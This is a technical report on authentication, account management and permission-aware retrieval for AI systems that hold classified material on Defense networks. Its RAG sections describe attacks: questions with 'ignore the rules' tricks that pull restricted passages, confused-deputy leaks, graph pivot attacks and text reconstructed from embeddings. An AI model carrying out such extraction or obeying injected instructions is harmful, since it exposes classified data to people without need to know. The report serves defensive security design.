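The current rules for unclassified and Secret networks are in the Department of Defense's *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA) for Unclassified & Secret DoD Networks* (2025). Before this memorandum, the permitted login methods depended on how much harm a leak from the system could do. The memorandum applies one order of preference to all systems:

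- Approved PKI comes first.
- If PKI is not usable, the system may use an approved alternative that combines at least two factors, such as a PIN and a physical device.
- A password alone is not acceptable, except in a few listed situations.

An authorising official, who accepts the risk of running a system, decides whether to allow an alternative to public key infrastructure (PKI). The official needs evidence that the case matches one on the department's list, or that PKI is infeasible. PKI counts as infeasible if the equipment cannot support it or if some users could not obtain a credential without great cost or hardship. The system must still require users who can use PKI to do so, where operationally feasible.

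Most exceptions that allow passwords apply to unclassified systems, such as school accounts for children and some medical devices. On Secret networks, the exceptions cover administrators who log in directly to a machine when the normal route is unavailable. For an emergency account, staff keep the password in a locked container, take it out only with two people present, and replace it after one use. The account must also alert other administrators when somebody uses it. This alert is especially important on the server that holds an AI system's document index, because an emergency account there could expose the whole collection.

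The memorandum also lists the approved alternatives by product:

| Authenticator | Unclassified networks, if PKI is not usable | Secret networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA SecurID hardware token | Allowed | Only after a PKI login to the network |
| SafeNet one-time password token | Allowed | Only after a PKI login to the network |
| YubiKey, a small hardware key, with approved functions | Allowed | Only after a PKI login to the network |
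| Okta Verify app with FastPass | Allowed | Barred |
| Passkey in the Microsoft Authenticator app | Allowed | Barred |
| MobileConnect, an Army and Air Force product | Allowed | Barred |
| myAuth, a login service for people without a CAC, among others | Depends on the authenticator used with it | Barred |

The analyst could, for example, log in to SIPRNet with her token and then enter a SecurID code in an old application that cannot read certificates. The code alone would not get her onto the network. Personal phones and computers are not allowed to connect to Secret networks.

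A passkey is a private key that replaces a password. Many consumer passkeys are copied to a cloud account so that they work on all the owner's devices. The memorandum prohibits this because department passkeys must stay on one piece of hardware. Administrators must turn copying off, have a second person verify the change, and check every month that it is still off.

Staff of Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, welcomed the new rules in Federal News Network's *DoD memo's use cases clarify mission impact of new policies*. Alex Antrim, one of its engineers, said the rules rightly focused on the credential instead of the plastic card that holds it. He also said that units could now use the approved list to give foreign partners tokens for Secret information. This seems to go further than the memorandum, whose procedures for people without a PKI credential apply only to unclassified networks. On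 Secret networks, every approved alternative requires a PKI login first.

### Stricter rules for privileged users

The memorandum defines IT privileged users to include system and database administrators, developers, and security analysts who manage audit logs. For an AI system, that covers the people who write its document filters and maintain its index. A trained representative must verify privileged users' identities in person before they can receive one of the alternative authenticators. Ordinary users can complete this step remotely on unclassified systems.

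Privileged users must also log in to the network with PKI before they use an alternative authenticator for an administrator account. They must do administrative work from a separate profile, on workstations approved for that purpose. This separation limits the damage if an administrator opens a malicious file while reading ordinary email, because the malware would run with the rights of the ordinary account.

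### Assurance levels

The National Institute of Standards and Technology grades identity proofing and login separately, each from 1 to 3. The identity assurance level (IAL) describes how carefully somebody verified the person before issuing the credential. The authenticator assurance level (AAL) describes how strong the credential is. AAL-2 requires two factors, and AAL-3 also requires a key that nobody can copy out of its hardware.

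The Department of Defense illustrates the difference with a CAC and a credential derived from it. A user who already has a CAC can log in with it to register another authenticator, such as an app. Nobody needs to examine her passport again, because the department did that before it issued the card. The levels are then:

| Credential | Identity assurance | Authenticator assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Common Access Card | IAL-3 | AAL-3 |
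| Authenticator derived from the card, without PKI | IAL-3 | Probably AAL-2 |

The department is as sure as before of who registered the app, but less sure that the same person is using it now.

An identity provider can lower the level too. Under the 2023 authentication instruction, a provider that protects its own signing key only to AAL-2 may not issue an assertion above AAL-2, even if the user logged in with an AAL-3 card. The application can therefore rely on:

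assurance of the login = min(AAL of the user's credential, AAL of the identity provider)

A hardware token for every analyst would not give an AI application AAL-3 logins if it received them through a weaker provider.

Derived credentials must also be linked to the original card, or they could stay valid after the card no longer is. If the department revokes a card for cause, such as the owner's dismissal, the issuer must immediately revoke all credentials derived from it. If the owner loses the card, the issuer suspends the derived credentials, which expire unless the owner gets a new card within 45 days.

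### Approving an account

A valid token identifies the analyst but does not give her an account on the AI system. For decades, staff requested access with DD Form 2875, which passed from one approver to the next on paper or as a PDF. The Department of War is replacing the form with an automated process, described in its *DoW ICAM Workflow Implementation Guide* (2026). ICAM (identity, credential and access management) covers the services that create identities, issue credentials and determine access.

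For the port analyst, the process would work like this:

1. A new posting appears in the personnel system, or a member of staff starts a request for her.
2. The software looks up her clearance, citizenship, security training and current post. If she lacks something essential, the request stops there.
3. The member of staff selects the AI system and the role she needs. The software can hide roles above her clearance.
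4. The software compares the request with the system owner's rules. It approves simple, low-risk access automatically and sends other requests to a person.
5. Her supervisor attests that she needs the access for her work. If a security manager also has to review the request, that happens after the supervisor's decision.
6. The software creates the account and records who approved it.
7. It then watches for changes in her post, clearance or employment, and compares the accounts that exist with those that somebody approved.

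The guide treats need-to-know and clearance checks as high-risk, yet it allows manual checks only until automated ones are technically feasible. Clearance checks are fairly straightforward to automate because an official database records clearances, but automating need-to-know checks is riskier because they depend on often outdated records of duties and projects.

When a supervisor approves an analyst's account on an AI system, the analyst may be able to search thousands of reports that the supervisor has never heard of. On a fuel-ordering system, by contrast, the supervisor has a good idea of what she will see. The approval should therefore only let her open the AI application, and separate checks should decide which documents the application may retrieve for her.

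### Removing an account

Removing access tends to get less attention than approving it because nobody is waiting for the removal. According to Federal News Network (2025), an Inspector General's report on the department's 2024 audit found weak access controls in its financial systems, including a failure to remove access on time. Those systems do not hold intelligence reports, but the same kinds of offices and forms have managed access to systems that do.

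The Department of War's *Automated Workflow for System Access* (2026), a February announcement, promised that getting access would take hours instead of weeks and that access would end "instantly" when a person left. The guide requires only that systems disable a leaver's account within 24 hours of the official notice, which may itself be late.

Under the guide, a person's access should eventually adjust automatically when they change jobs. In the near term, a transfer may only produce an alert for manual review, and the person can keep their old access until someone acts on the alert.

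### One identity service for the Secret network

Automated removal works only for systems connected to a shared identity service. The Department of Defense's *Implementation of Enterprise Identity, Credential, and Access Management* (August 2025) ordered a single such service for the department's Secret networks. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the department's shared computing, is to provide it. Systems and applications on those networks must join by September 2027.

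The armed services and agencies had 180 days, until 1 February 2026, to submit their plans, and they must report progress every month. A service may keep its own identity system only for tactical needs that the central one cannot meet, and it must connect the two. Any organisation that cannot join or will miss the deadline must request an exception.

This arrangement lets an AI system get a user's attributes from one place, and one change there can end her access to the AI system and all the document collections behind it. But an attacker or dishonest administrator who can alter the central service can affect every connected system at once.

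Progress has been uneven, and the Army had a head start. Its identity service covered more than 300 applications on the classified side and about 1,600 on NIPRNet by September 2025, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Extending ICAM into field units as the Army readies automated account provisioning* (2025). In August 2025 the Army also stopped accepting the PDF access form for its systems on NIPRNet and SIPRNet (U.S. Army, 2025). The Department of the Navy has ordered the form retired from 30 September 2027, the last day of its own timetable.

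That timetable called for automated workflows on half of the systems it covered by the end of June 2026. The department does not appear to have published what share it had automated by then. Brian Hermann, who is responsible for buying cyber systems at DISA, told MeriTalk and other outlets that month that thousands of applications had modernised at different speeds and had not uniformly adopted approved identity services.

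DISA is now looking for a replacement for the central service itself. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, describes a notice to industry from November 2026 that lists several faults in the current one:

- its directories of users are fragmented;
- the hub that lets people use systems outside their own service has "severe latency";
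- its older authorisation methods cannot evaluate a user's attributes dynamically.

The last fault is serious for AI systems that hold classified material, because filtering documents for each user depends on current attributes. DISA wants a prototype for both unclassified and Secret networks, and requires a changeover without unscheduled downtime on the systems that depend on the service. Companies had until 30 November to respond, about ten months before the deadline for Secret systems to join. Connecting applications to the old service and then moving them to a new one in that time will be difficult, so some exceptions or late arrivals seem likely.

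### How long withdrawn access keeps working

Revoking a user's access does not necessarily end a session that is already open. Suppose an AI system checks access only at login and then lets the session run for eight hours. If an analyst logs in just before 09:00 and a security officer withdraws her access at 09:00, she can keep asking questions until almost 17:00.

In eight hours, someone asking the AI system one question a minute could draw on 9,600 passages, counting repeats, if each answer used 20. With a filing cabinet or an ordinary search page, they would have to find and open each document themselves.

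A delay before the account is disabled adds to the total:

longest delay = time to disable the account + maximum session length

If it takes the full 24 hours that the guide allows, and disabling the account does not close open sessions, the longest delay is 32 hours. Rechecking during the session shortens it:

| Arrangement | Latest time she can ask a question |
|---|---|
| Account disabled after 24 hours; eight-hour sessions without rechecking | Almost 17:00 the next day |
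| Account disabled at once; eight-hour sessions without rechecking | Almost 17:00 |
| Account disabled at once; recheck every hour | Almost 10:00 |
| Account disabled at once; recheck every 15 minutes | Almost 09:15 |
| Account disabled at once; recheck before every question | 09:00 |

Shorter sessions also help, but they force every user to log in more often. A recheck can run in the background without interrupting anyone.

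Verifying a user has to cover more than the certificate. If an analyst leaves a compartment at 09:00 but keeps her job, her token remains valid and a certificate check will succeed all day. The system needs to look up her compartments again before it retrieves a document. It should also check them when she reopens a saved conversation, since it may contain passages she is no longer allowed to read.

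The first version of the Department of Defense's *DoD ICAM Workflow Implementation Guide* (2026), from January, included the 24-hour limit but did not require checks throughout a session. The August version also requires systems to re-evaluate a user's attributes continuously, without relying on stored results. DISA's account of its current service suggests that many systems cannot yet do this.

### Rechecking on poor connections

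On a good network, frequent rechecking is practical. If all of CamoGPT's 75,000 users were logged in at once, checking each of them every 15 minutes would mean 300,000 checks an hour, or about 83 a second. A separate check for every retrieved document would multiply that number, but an application could avoid this by looking up a user's attributes once per question and comparing them with the documents' labels itself.

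A ship or a field headquarters may have a slow satellite link, or none for days. If the connection prevents the system from rechecking a user's access, the system can either lock the user out, possibly in the middle of an operation, or rely on the last information it received and risk serving someone who has since lost access.

The department generally prefers to keep people working. GovCIO Media's *DISA Boosts ICAM to Enhance Zero Trust* describes local copies of the identity service that synchronise with the central one and continue to run when disconnected. The Army has tested similar equipment with an operational unit during exercises. The aim is to keep account data correct when the network drops out and to store logs locally until the connection returns.

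A local copy cannot receive a revocation that headquarters issues after the link fails. If headquarters revokes someone's access on Monday morning and the link returns on Thursday, that person may have had three extra days of access. The October 2025 memorandum accepts this risk and tells operators at sites where links can fail to store revocation data and update it when they can. It also lets an authorising official keep derived credentials valid for up to 45 days after the owner loses the original card. Elsewhere, the issuer would suspend those credentials until the owner had a new card.

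The August 2026 guide's ban on stored results is hard to reconcile with this. A sensible compromise for a deployed AI system would be to allow continued but narrower access during an outage. The local index could hold only what the unit needs for its mission, and the most sensitive compartments could close after a few hours without contact. Local commanders also need a way to revoke someone's access themselves, because they may know about a problem before headquarters does.

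### What a login cannot show

A successful login is good evidence that someone with the right token and PIN was at the computer when the session began. The analyst may since have walked away from an unlocked screen, or she may have lent her token and PIN to a colleague. Rechecking her account and attributes does not detect either problem, because they are the same whoever is typing.

Computers can lock when the user removes the token or stops typing for a few minutes. An AI system could also ask for the PIN again before an especially sensitive search or an export. The PIN request would stop a passer-by who found the screen unlocked, but not a colleague who had both the token and the PIN. Asking too often would annoy users and could tempt them to leave their tokens in the reader.

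Login also cannot show that the analyst has a reason to ask a particular question. Her supervisor may have approved the account months earlier, for a job that has since changed. She would use the same valid certificate to search for reports about a neighbour or a former colleague as to ask about fuel, so detecting misuse by correctly identified users requires checking what they do after they log in.

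## Restricting what the model retrieves to what the user may read

Once a user has logged in and the system has her verified identity and attributes, it has to limit what the model reads on her behalf. The main way to do this is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which lets the system choose different passages for different users. RAG also lets the model use classified reports that were never in its training data.

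*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), an April article in Fortune, illustrates the idea with an example from Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst. An analyst who works on Iraq should not read secret sources' reports on Chinese military technology. If her AI assistant could draw on everything the agency held, she could ask it for the real names of the agency's sources in Asia. With RAG, the assistant searches a library that holds only documents for her work on Iraq, so it finds nothing when she asks about China.

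Several of the people quoted in the article sell such systems, or did until recently. Raymond runs Unstructured, which prepares documents for these libraries. The article also quotes the head of Arize AI, which monitors RAG systems, and the founder of Ask Sage, which sells one to the Pentagon. Their account of the design is sound but leaves out most of the ways the filtering can fail.

### From document to answer

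Software prepares the collection before anyone asks a question:

1. It splits each document into passages, often a few paragraphs long.
2. It attaches a label to each passage.
3. It converts each passage into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents its meaning. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
4. It stores the text, label and embedding in an index.

The remaining steps happen when the port logistics analyst asks why fuel deliveries are late:

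5. The application gets her current clearance, compartments, nationality and project from the identity service.
6. It converts her question into an embedding and sends it to the index with those attributes.
7. The index returns the passages that are closest in meaning to her question and that she may read.
8. The application puts these passages in the model's input, and the model writes an answer.

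Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, express the rule for step 7 as a set. For a question q and a user u, the search should return

{d : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

where d is a document, θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. Search software calculates only the first condition unless somebody adds the second.

The attributes in step 6 have to come from the identity service, and a server has to attach them. If a program on the analyst's computer supplied them, anyone who altered that program could add a compartment. The model should not supply them either, because an instruction hidden in a document could redirect it. In Arceo and Narsing's design, the user's computer controls the question but cannot change how the server searches.

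### The confused deputy

Probably the most common design error is to let the application search with its service account's rights instead of the user's. The service account needs to read every document to build the index, and developers may then use the same account to answer questions. An answer to the port analyst can then draw on a report that she could not open herself. No check fails, because she has logged in correctly and the account is allowed to read everything.

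In what security engineers call the confused deputy problem, a user asks a program (the deputy) to do something the user has no right to do, and the program uses its own access rights to do it. The name comes from an old incident that *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write usage statistics in a protected folder that also held a billing file. A user with no right to change the billing file named it as the place for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a modern case in which an employee asks an assistant for everyone's salary, and the assistant can read the personnel database but the employee cannot.

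A leak through a language model can be hard to notice. Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions, writing in Federal News Network's *Securing AI in federal and defense missions*, describes an analyst who receives a summary of a document above her access level. She never sees the original, but the summary is still a data spill, a release of classified information to someone not authorized to see it. The document store's log would show only that the service account had opened a file, which it does routinely. Wilcom recommends that the AI system's own log also record which model ran and which filters it applied.

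One remedy is to pass the analyst's identity to the document store and let the store check her rights. The store can then deny her access even if the application has a fault. Another remedy is to keep the service account but attach a filter built from her attributes to every search. This is easier to add to an older store, but a single search without the filter can return documents she may not read.

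*A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a weaker check, in which a gateway confirms that a person may use the service account before forwarding her request. That is enough if everyone who may use the account may also see everything it can read. If the index has many compartments, the analyst could pass the check and still receive a passage from a compartment she is not in. The same problem arises with every tool an AI agent calls.

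### An experiment with and without the filter

Arceo and Narsing, of the software company Red Hat, measured the filter's effect using three fictional departments (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. They sent 300 questions in which a user from one department asked for another department's material. Without a permission check, 98% to 100% of these questions returned at least one forbidden passage. With a check on the user's attributes, none did.

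The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, mostly to contact the login server, while the model took three to seven seconds to answer. The team also tried 90 questions containing tricks, such as an instruction to ignore the rules. Between 62% and 80% of these questions retrieved restricted material without the filter, and none did with it. The wording of a question made no difference because the restricted passages never reached the model.

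The high leakage without a filter is unsurprising, since the questions were designed to retrieve forbidden documents and nothing blocked them. The zero leakage with the filter is more useful, but the test was easy. Each document belonged to one department and was correctly labelled, and the test excluded dishonest administrators and a compromised server. A classified collection has overlapping compartments, release markings and many labelling errors.

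Research on RAG protection more generally has the same weakness. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 118 studies and found that 108 reported an improvement, but researchers had almost always tested their own defences. Only 16 of the 118 considered an attacker who was an authorised user, which is the most important case on a classified network because every ordinary user there is authorised to read something.

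### Filtering after the search

The simplest design searches the whole collection, takes the best matches and removes those the user may not read. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, a guide to a permissions tool, describes two ways to do this. The application can check each match separately, or get a list of everything the user may read and keep only the matches on that list.

This can leave very little for the model. Suppose the analyst may read 20% of the passages and the system filters the top 10. On average, two survive. If permissions are independent of rank, the chance that none survive is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In general, if she may read a share p of the collection and the system fetches k passages, then:

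average number left = k × p

chance that none are left = (1 − p)ᵏ

| Share of passages she may read | Average left from the top 10 | Chance that none are left | Passages to fetch for an average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 20% | 2 | 11% | 25 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 60% | 100 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 90% | 500 |

If an analyst may read 20% of the collection, fetching 25 passages leaves five readable ones on average, but the system must fetch 44 for a 95% chance of leaving at least five.

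Whether a user may read a document is rarely independent of how high it ranks in the search results. If the analyst asks about her own port, the best matches probably come from reports she may read, so more of them remain after filtering. If her question happens to touch on a secret operation, restricted reports may fill the top of the list and be removed, which leaves her with the poorest answer on the subject where a mistake could matter most.

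In another of Arceo and Narsing's tests, filtering after the search leaked nothing but missed more of the correct passages as the collection grew. Recall, the share of the correct passages that the search found, fell from 1.000 with 100 passages to 0.100 with 1,000 and 0.002 with 50,000, although the system fetched five times as many candidates as it needed. The exact figures depend on the test data, but classified collections can be far larger than 50,000 passages.

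Late filtering also moves restricted text further than necessary. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which fetching first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of basic queries. That figure probably counts passages that reached the retrieval software, since Arceo and Narsing's late filter kept them out of the results. Even when the filter works, the application has already handled the text and may have written some of it to an error log or a cache. A user who sees a message such as "eight results removed" would also learn that restricted material on her subject exists.

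Checking only the finished answer is weaker still. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removed short sequences copied from protected documents. It eliminated long verbatim copying, but paraphrases could still pass through, and an attacker who could ask three questions and adapt them recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

### Filtering before the search

In the second design, the index filters passages by the user's permissions, then ranks those that remain. Each search includes a condition, such as "the user's label dominates the passage's label and the user's nationality is on its release list". *A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) proposes a version for NATO clearance levels but does not test it.

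If the database engine itself applies the condition, an application developer cannot forget to apply it in one part of the program. Liu and colleagues report a test in which this change cut leakage between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, but that is a difference of about two queries and is weak evidence by itself. A better argument for filtering early is that later software cannot leak a passage it never received.

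Early filtering can be slow. To avoid comparing a question with every passage, many indexes link each embedding to its nearest neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the best match. When most of the neighbours are off limits, it has to examine more of them. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate the extra work with an inflation factor:

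λ = passages in the index ÷ passages in the index that the user may read

They round λ up to a whole number and widen the search by that factor. λ is 5 for a user who may read 20% of the index and 100 for one who may read 1%. Users with the narrowest access therefore get the slowest searches, unless the operator accepts that the system will miss some passages.

A shared index can also reveal a very small amount of information through its rankings. Keyword search usually gives more weight to rare words, and it may measure rarity across the whole collection, including passages the user cannot read. A code name that is common in restricted reports could then affect the order of the user's results. An operator could avoid this by keeping the most sensitive compartments in a separate index.

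### Separate indexes

The third design stores each group of passages in a separate index and opens only the indexes that the user may search. If the analyst is not in compartment C, her question never reaches the index for C.

Storage and speed depend on how the operator divides the collection. In *HoneyBee*, Zhong, Lentz and colleagues (2025) tested several arrangements on a million Wikipedia passages, with artificial permissions modelled on those of large organisations. One index per role took 3.5 to 7 times as much storage as a single shared index, because each passage was copied into the index of every role that could read it. One index for each combination of roles took up to 408 times as much and was only slightly faster.

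The researchers' own system copies selected passages into overlapping indexes. It answered up to six times faster than a shared index with late filtering, using 1.4 times the storage. When the researchers assigned permissions at random, the gain in speed fell to 1.3-fold and the system used 1.9 times the storage. When users could read about 29% of the collection on average, even a full index for each role was hardly faster than the shared one.

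Han and colleagues later built a system that was about 9 to 43 times faster than HoneyBee across three datasets. It groups passages by the exact set of roles that may read them, then copies or merges groups within a storage limit. It searches groups in which the user may read every passage before it tries those in which the user may read only some passages. Merging saves storage but puts passages with different permissions into one index, which then needs a filter. An operator should therefore exclude the most sensitive compartments from merging, even if merging them would make searches much faster.

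Both studies assume that someone with two roles may read whatever either role may read. Compartments are stricter, because a user needs access to both A and B to read a passage that belongs to both. An operator could instead create one index for each exact label, store every passage once, and search each index whose label the user's label dominates. With the 21 labels in Sandhu's military example, each question would need at most 21 searches. If the operator also divided the collection by 10 release markings and 50 projects, there could be up to 10,500 indexes.

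Wilcom argues against separate "bins" of classified data because they duplicate documents, lose context and are complicated to run. He prefers a single index with strong attribute filtering. A single index is reasonable for access conditions such as projects, which are numerous and change often, but one faulty filter can expose anything in the collection.

| | Filter after the search | Filter before the search | Separate indexes |
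|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Poor for users who may read only a small share | Good if the search goes far enough | Good, though the system has to merge several ranked lists |
| Speed | Fast, until the system has to fetch many more candidates | Slower as the user's share falls | Fast for each index, but a question may need many |
| Storage | One copy of each passage | One copy of each passage | One copy if divided by exact label; several if divided by role |
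| What handles restricted passages | The index and the application | The index only | Only the indexes that hold them |
| What a filtering error can expose | Anything in the collection | Anything in the collection | The contents of any index opened by mistake |

The designs work well together. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends filtering by stored attributes, a second check after the search, and separate storage for the most restricted material. On a classified network, this would mean separate indexes for tightly held compartments and a shared, filtered index for everything else. The check after the search is a poor main filter, but it takes little computation as a second one because it covers only the few passages about to enter the model's input.

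### Links between permitted and restricted passages

Some systems also store a graph of people, places and units, with links to the passages that mention them. After an ordinary search, they follow these links to find related material. A permitted passage about a fuel depot might name a ship, and the ship's entry might lead to a restricted passage about its next mission.

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, tested this on artificial company data and Enron emails. The measured risk of reaching a forbidden item was as high as 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the first search alone was secure. Nobody had to plant anything, because different groups' documents naturally mentioned the same names. Checking permissions again when the system followed a link brought the risk close to zero.

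Thornton reports that this held even when up to 10% of labels were forged. But Liu and colleagues, discussing the same work, list such systems as still vulnerable when 5% to 10% of labels are randomly wrong.

### Passages that lose their labels

Passages taken from a correctly marked document can have missing or incorrect markings. The overall marking may appear only on the cover page, and software that cuts text at a fixed length may leave a paragraph's mark in the previous passage. Converting a scanned report to plain text can also drop headers and footers. According to Wilcom's commentary, every passage needs its own record of classification, handling restrictions, source system, compartments and existing access lists.

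When the software splits a document into passages, it should copy the labels from the source to each passage. A passage that includes parts of two paragraphs needs their combined label. A passage without a readable label should stay out of search results until someone has checked it. An error rate of one in a thousand would still leave 10,000 wrongly labelled passages to correct in an index of ten million.

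A language model can infer missing permissions from the text, but it makes far too many errors to decide who may read classified passages. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a system that uses a model to filter questions and answers according to the user's role. It was right on 85% of 389 queries, and Liu and colleagues report that a simple fixed filter scored slightly better on a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms. They also cite a confidentiality filter that caught only about 74% of the relevant cases when users left out the name of the project. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that access decisions should follow fixed rules outside the model. A model's guesses could still help a person clear a backlog of unlabelled text.

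### Permissions that change after indexing

Looking up the analyst's attributes for each question accounts for changes to her access. Changes to a document's label are harder to handle because the index stores a copy of the label with each passage. If security officers move 5,000 reports of 40 passages each into a new compartment, the system has to update 200,000 labels. If the index copies changes from the document store once a night, people outside the compartment may be able to search the reports for almost another day.

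One solution is to store only a document number with each passage and look up the document's current label during the search. A label change then needs to be made only once per document, but the lookups slow down every search. A faster compromise is to filter with the copied labels, then check the 20 or so selected passages against the document store before the model reads them. This second check removes passages from documents that have become more restricted. If a document has become less restricted, the first filter still removes its passages, so users may miss material they are now allowed to read until the copied labels are updated, but this delay leaks nothing.

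With separate indexes, a new permission may also require moving the passages themselves. Zhong and colleagues found that their system could add a few new roles without slowing much, but that rebuilding the indexes worked better after more than about five. Han and colleagues note that removing many passages from a shared index can break the links that searches follow and force a complete rebuild. For a large collection, security staff and system operators therefore need to agree how long old permissions may stay in use during a rebuild.

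### Text recovered from embeddings

Software can reconstruct part of the original text from an embedding, which is a list of numbers. Search filters do not prevent this if someone can copy the index files directly, as a database administrator or a person with access to backups might.

Deleting a record may not prevent someone from recovering its contents. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) examined three common index programs. ChromaDB and Weaviate hid a deleted record from searches but did not free its space on disk, and the tested index in FAISS had no delete function. The team then used a published program to reconstruct text from the deleted embeddings of 98 short biographies, and recovered 25.5% of the people's names and 46.4% of the places. In a separate test on 50 records whose names and places appeared nowhere else in the collection, they recovered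 identifying information from nine.

The results varied greatly with the type of text. The same program recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes, which are full of medical shorthand. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the program's lack of training on similar text rather than to a strong defence. Military reports also use a lot of abbreviations, so a general-purpose program might do badly on them, but a foreign intelligence service could train a better one.

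Embeddings and backups of the index therefore need the same classification as their source text. If someone uploads a Top Secret report to the Secret network by mistake, removing it from search results is not enough, because its embeddings may still be on the disk and in last night's backup.

Chakraborttii and colleagues propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when a record must be deleted. In their tests, this reduced recovery to 0% and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records. The method works only if no copy of the key survives, and they found that ordinary deletion from a database could leave the key recoverable too. They recommend keeping keys in separate hardware. An operator also needs a different key for each group of records it may have to erase separately.

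Other methods protect embeddings while they are in use. Liu and colleagues describe a form of encryption that preserves the distances between embeddings, so searches still work. It cut the score for reconstructed text from 83 to 12, where 100 would be a perfect match. None of these methods limits what the model can quote from a passage it has received.

### Caches, saved chats and shared memory

An answer cache stores replies to reuse when someone asks a similar question. Suppose a planner in compartment C asks when a ship will sail, and the port analyst, who is not in C, later asks the same thing. If the cache ignores permissions, she gets the planner's answer without the search filter running. The system should store a label with each cached answer and compare it with the new user's attributes. It could also keep a separate cache for each set of permissions, but on a system with many compartments,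 few users would share a cache, so it would save little time.

Saved chats also carry material forward. According to Arceo and Narsing, one of the main weaknesses of shared AI systems is that conversations build up context without a fresh permission check at each turn. German reports that secure systems often erase questions and answers when a session ends. That removes the old material but also the analyst's record of her work. *Burn-After-Use for Preventing Data Leakage through a Secure Multi-Tenant Architecture* (2026) combines its own form of deletion, which it calls Burn-After-Use, with a separate model instance for each department. No prompt in its tests extracted another department's data. The tests also looked for leaks through shared logs, which can outlast a deleted conversation.

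Shared chats add a further problem because several people read each answer. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces Authorization Must Follow the Audience* points out that systems often check permissions when they retrieve a document but not for everyone who will see the result. If the planner asks a question in a group chat that includes the analyst, the system should retrieve only what both may read. In a large group, this can exclude much of the collection. If each of four people may read half the collection and their permissions are independent, only about 6% is open to all four, though members of one team would normally share much more.

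Some assistants also have a long-term memory, which stores facts from one conversation for use in others. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, labels each stored fact with its audience, the people present when the assistant recorded it. The assistant may use the fact later only if everyone in the new conversation belongs to that audience:

current viewers ⊆ audience of the fact

If the planner and the analyst discuss a delivery in a group chat, the assistant may later use what they said with either of them. It does not use facts from the planner's private chat in the group. If the system cannot identify someone in the conversation, it uses only public facts. It shows a summary of several facts only to people who may see all of them, unless it can keep the facts separate.

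Liu tested the method on 10,000 computer-generated histories of conversations among several people. Ordinary memory search, which ignored the audience, put forbidden facts into 82% of the model's inputs. Two versions of the new method put none into 200,000 inputs. They also raised recall of the facts that the audience was entitled to by 0.30, because forbidden facts no longer took up space in the results. The guarantee assumes that the system identifies everyone correctly and that no other route leads into the memory.

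In addition to an audience label, the memory on a classified network has to store each fact's classification, compartments and project. The system has to check these against the user's current attributes each time it uses the fact, because an analyst who was present when a colleague mentioned a convoy in March may have no need to know about it after changing jobs in June.

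## Training on classified material and dividing what the model learns

A model can search for classified documents when a user asks a question, which leaves its weights unchanged. An operator can also train the model on classified reports so that it can use them without a search. Training may improve the model's grasp of military abbreviations and of patterns spread across more documents than a search would return. It also puts the reports' contents into the model's weights, where search filters cannot control access to them.

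Fleshman and Van Durme argue for training in *AdapterSwap* (2024) because a search can miss relevant documents or return distracting ones, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. In their experiments, each separately trained set of weights covered an average of more than 50 million tokens (words or parts of words). Models now accept much longer inputs than they did in 2024, which weakens the argument, but an intelligence archive still would not fit into a single input. An operator can also combine the two methods, using training for general familiarity with a subject and search for particular facts.

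### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies could train models on classified data. Until then, according to The Decoder's summary, the department had let models read such data but not learn from it. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a security clearance to see any of it. The Pentagon planned to test the models with unclassified data first. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* adds that the models trained on classified data would be separate, military versions of the companies' models.

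beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data* quotes the original article's warning that surveillance reports or battlefield assessments "could become embedded into the models themselves". Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, gave the example of a model that had learned an operative's name and might reveal it to people elsewhere in the department with no need to know it. Keeping the model on a Top Secret network would not help, because all of those people could have Top Secret clearances.

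Under the plan, owning the data would not by itself settle who controls the trained weights, which would need the same protection as the reports. A clearance does not give company staff a need to know, yet an engineer investigating a training fault might have to look at examples from any report in the set.

There seem to be no public reports that training on classified material has begun. In September, Vincent described the models on GenAI.mil as "government-tuned", but that platform is unclassified. For classified systems, she reported only the change of vendors. Emil Michael told her and other reporters that the leading model changes every month, or perhaps every week. The department would have to repeat any classified training each time it switched models.

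### Why weights resist access control

A document store can label a report, check the label at each request and delete the report when necessary. None of this works for a fact in a model's weights, such as an operative's name. Training stores the fact through small changes to a very large number of weights, which also affect answers on other subjects, so there is no single place to attach a label. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that cleanly separating restricted knowledge from general ability inside a model is nearly impossible without making the model worse.

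Deleting what a model has learned is just as hard. Researchers have developed ways to edit a fact in the weights, but Fleshman and Van Durme point out that none can guarantee the complete removal of a training example. The reliable method is to retrain the model without that example.

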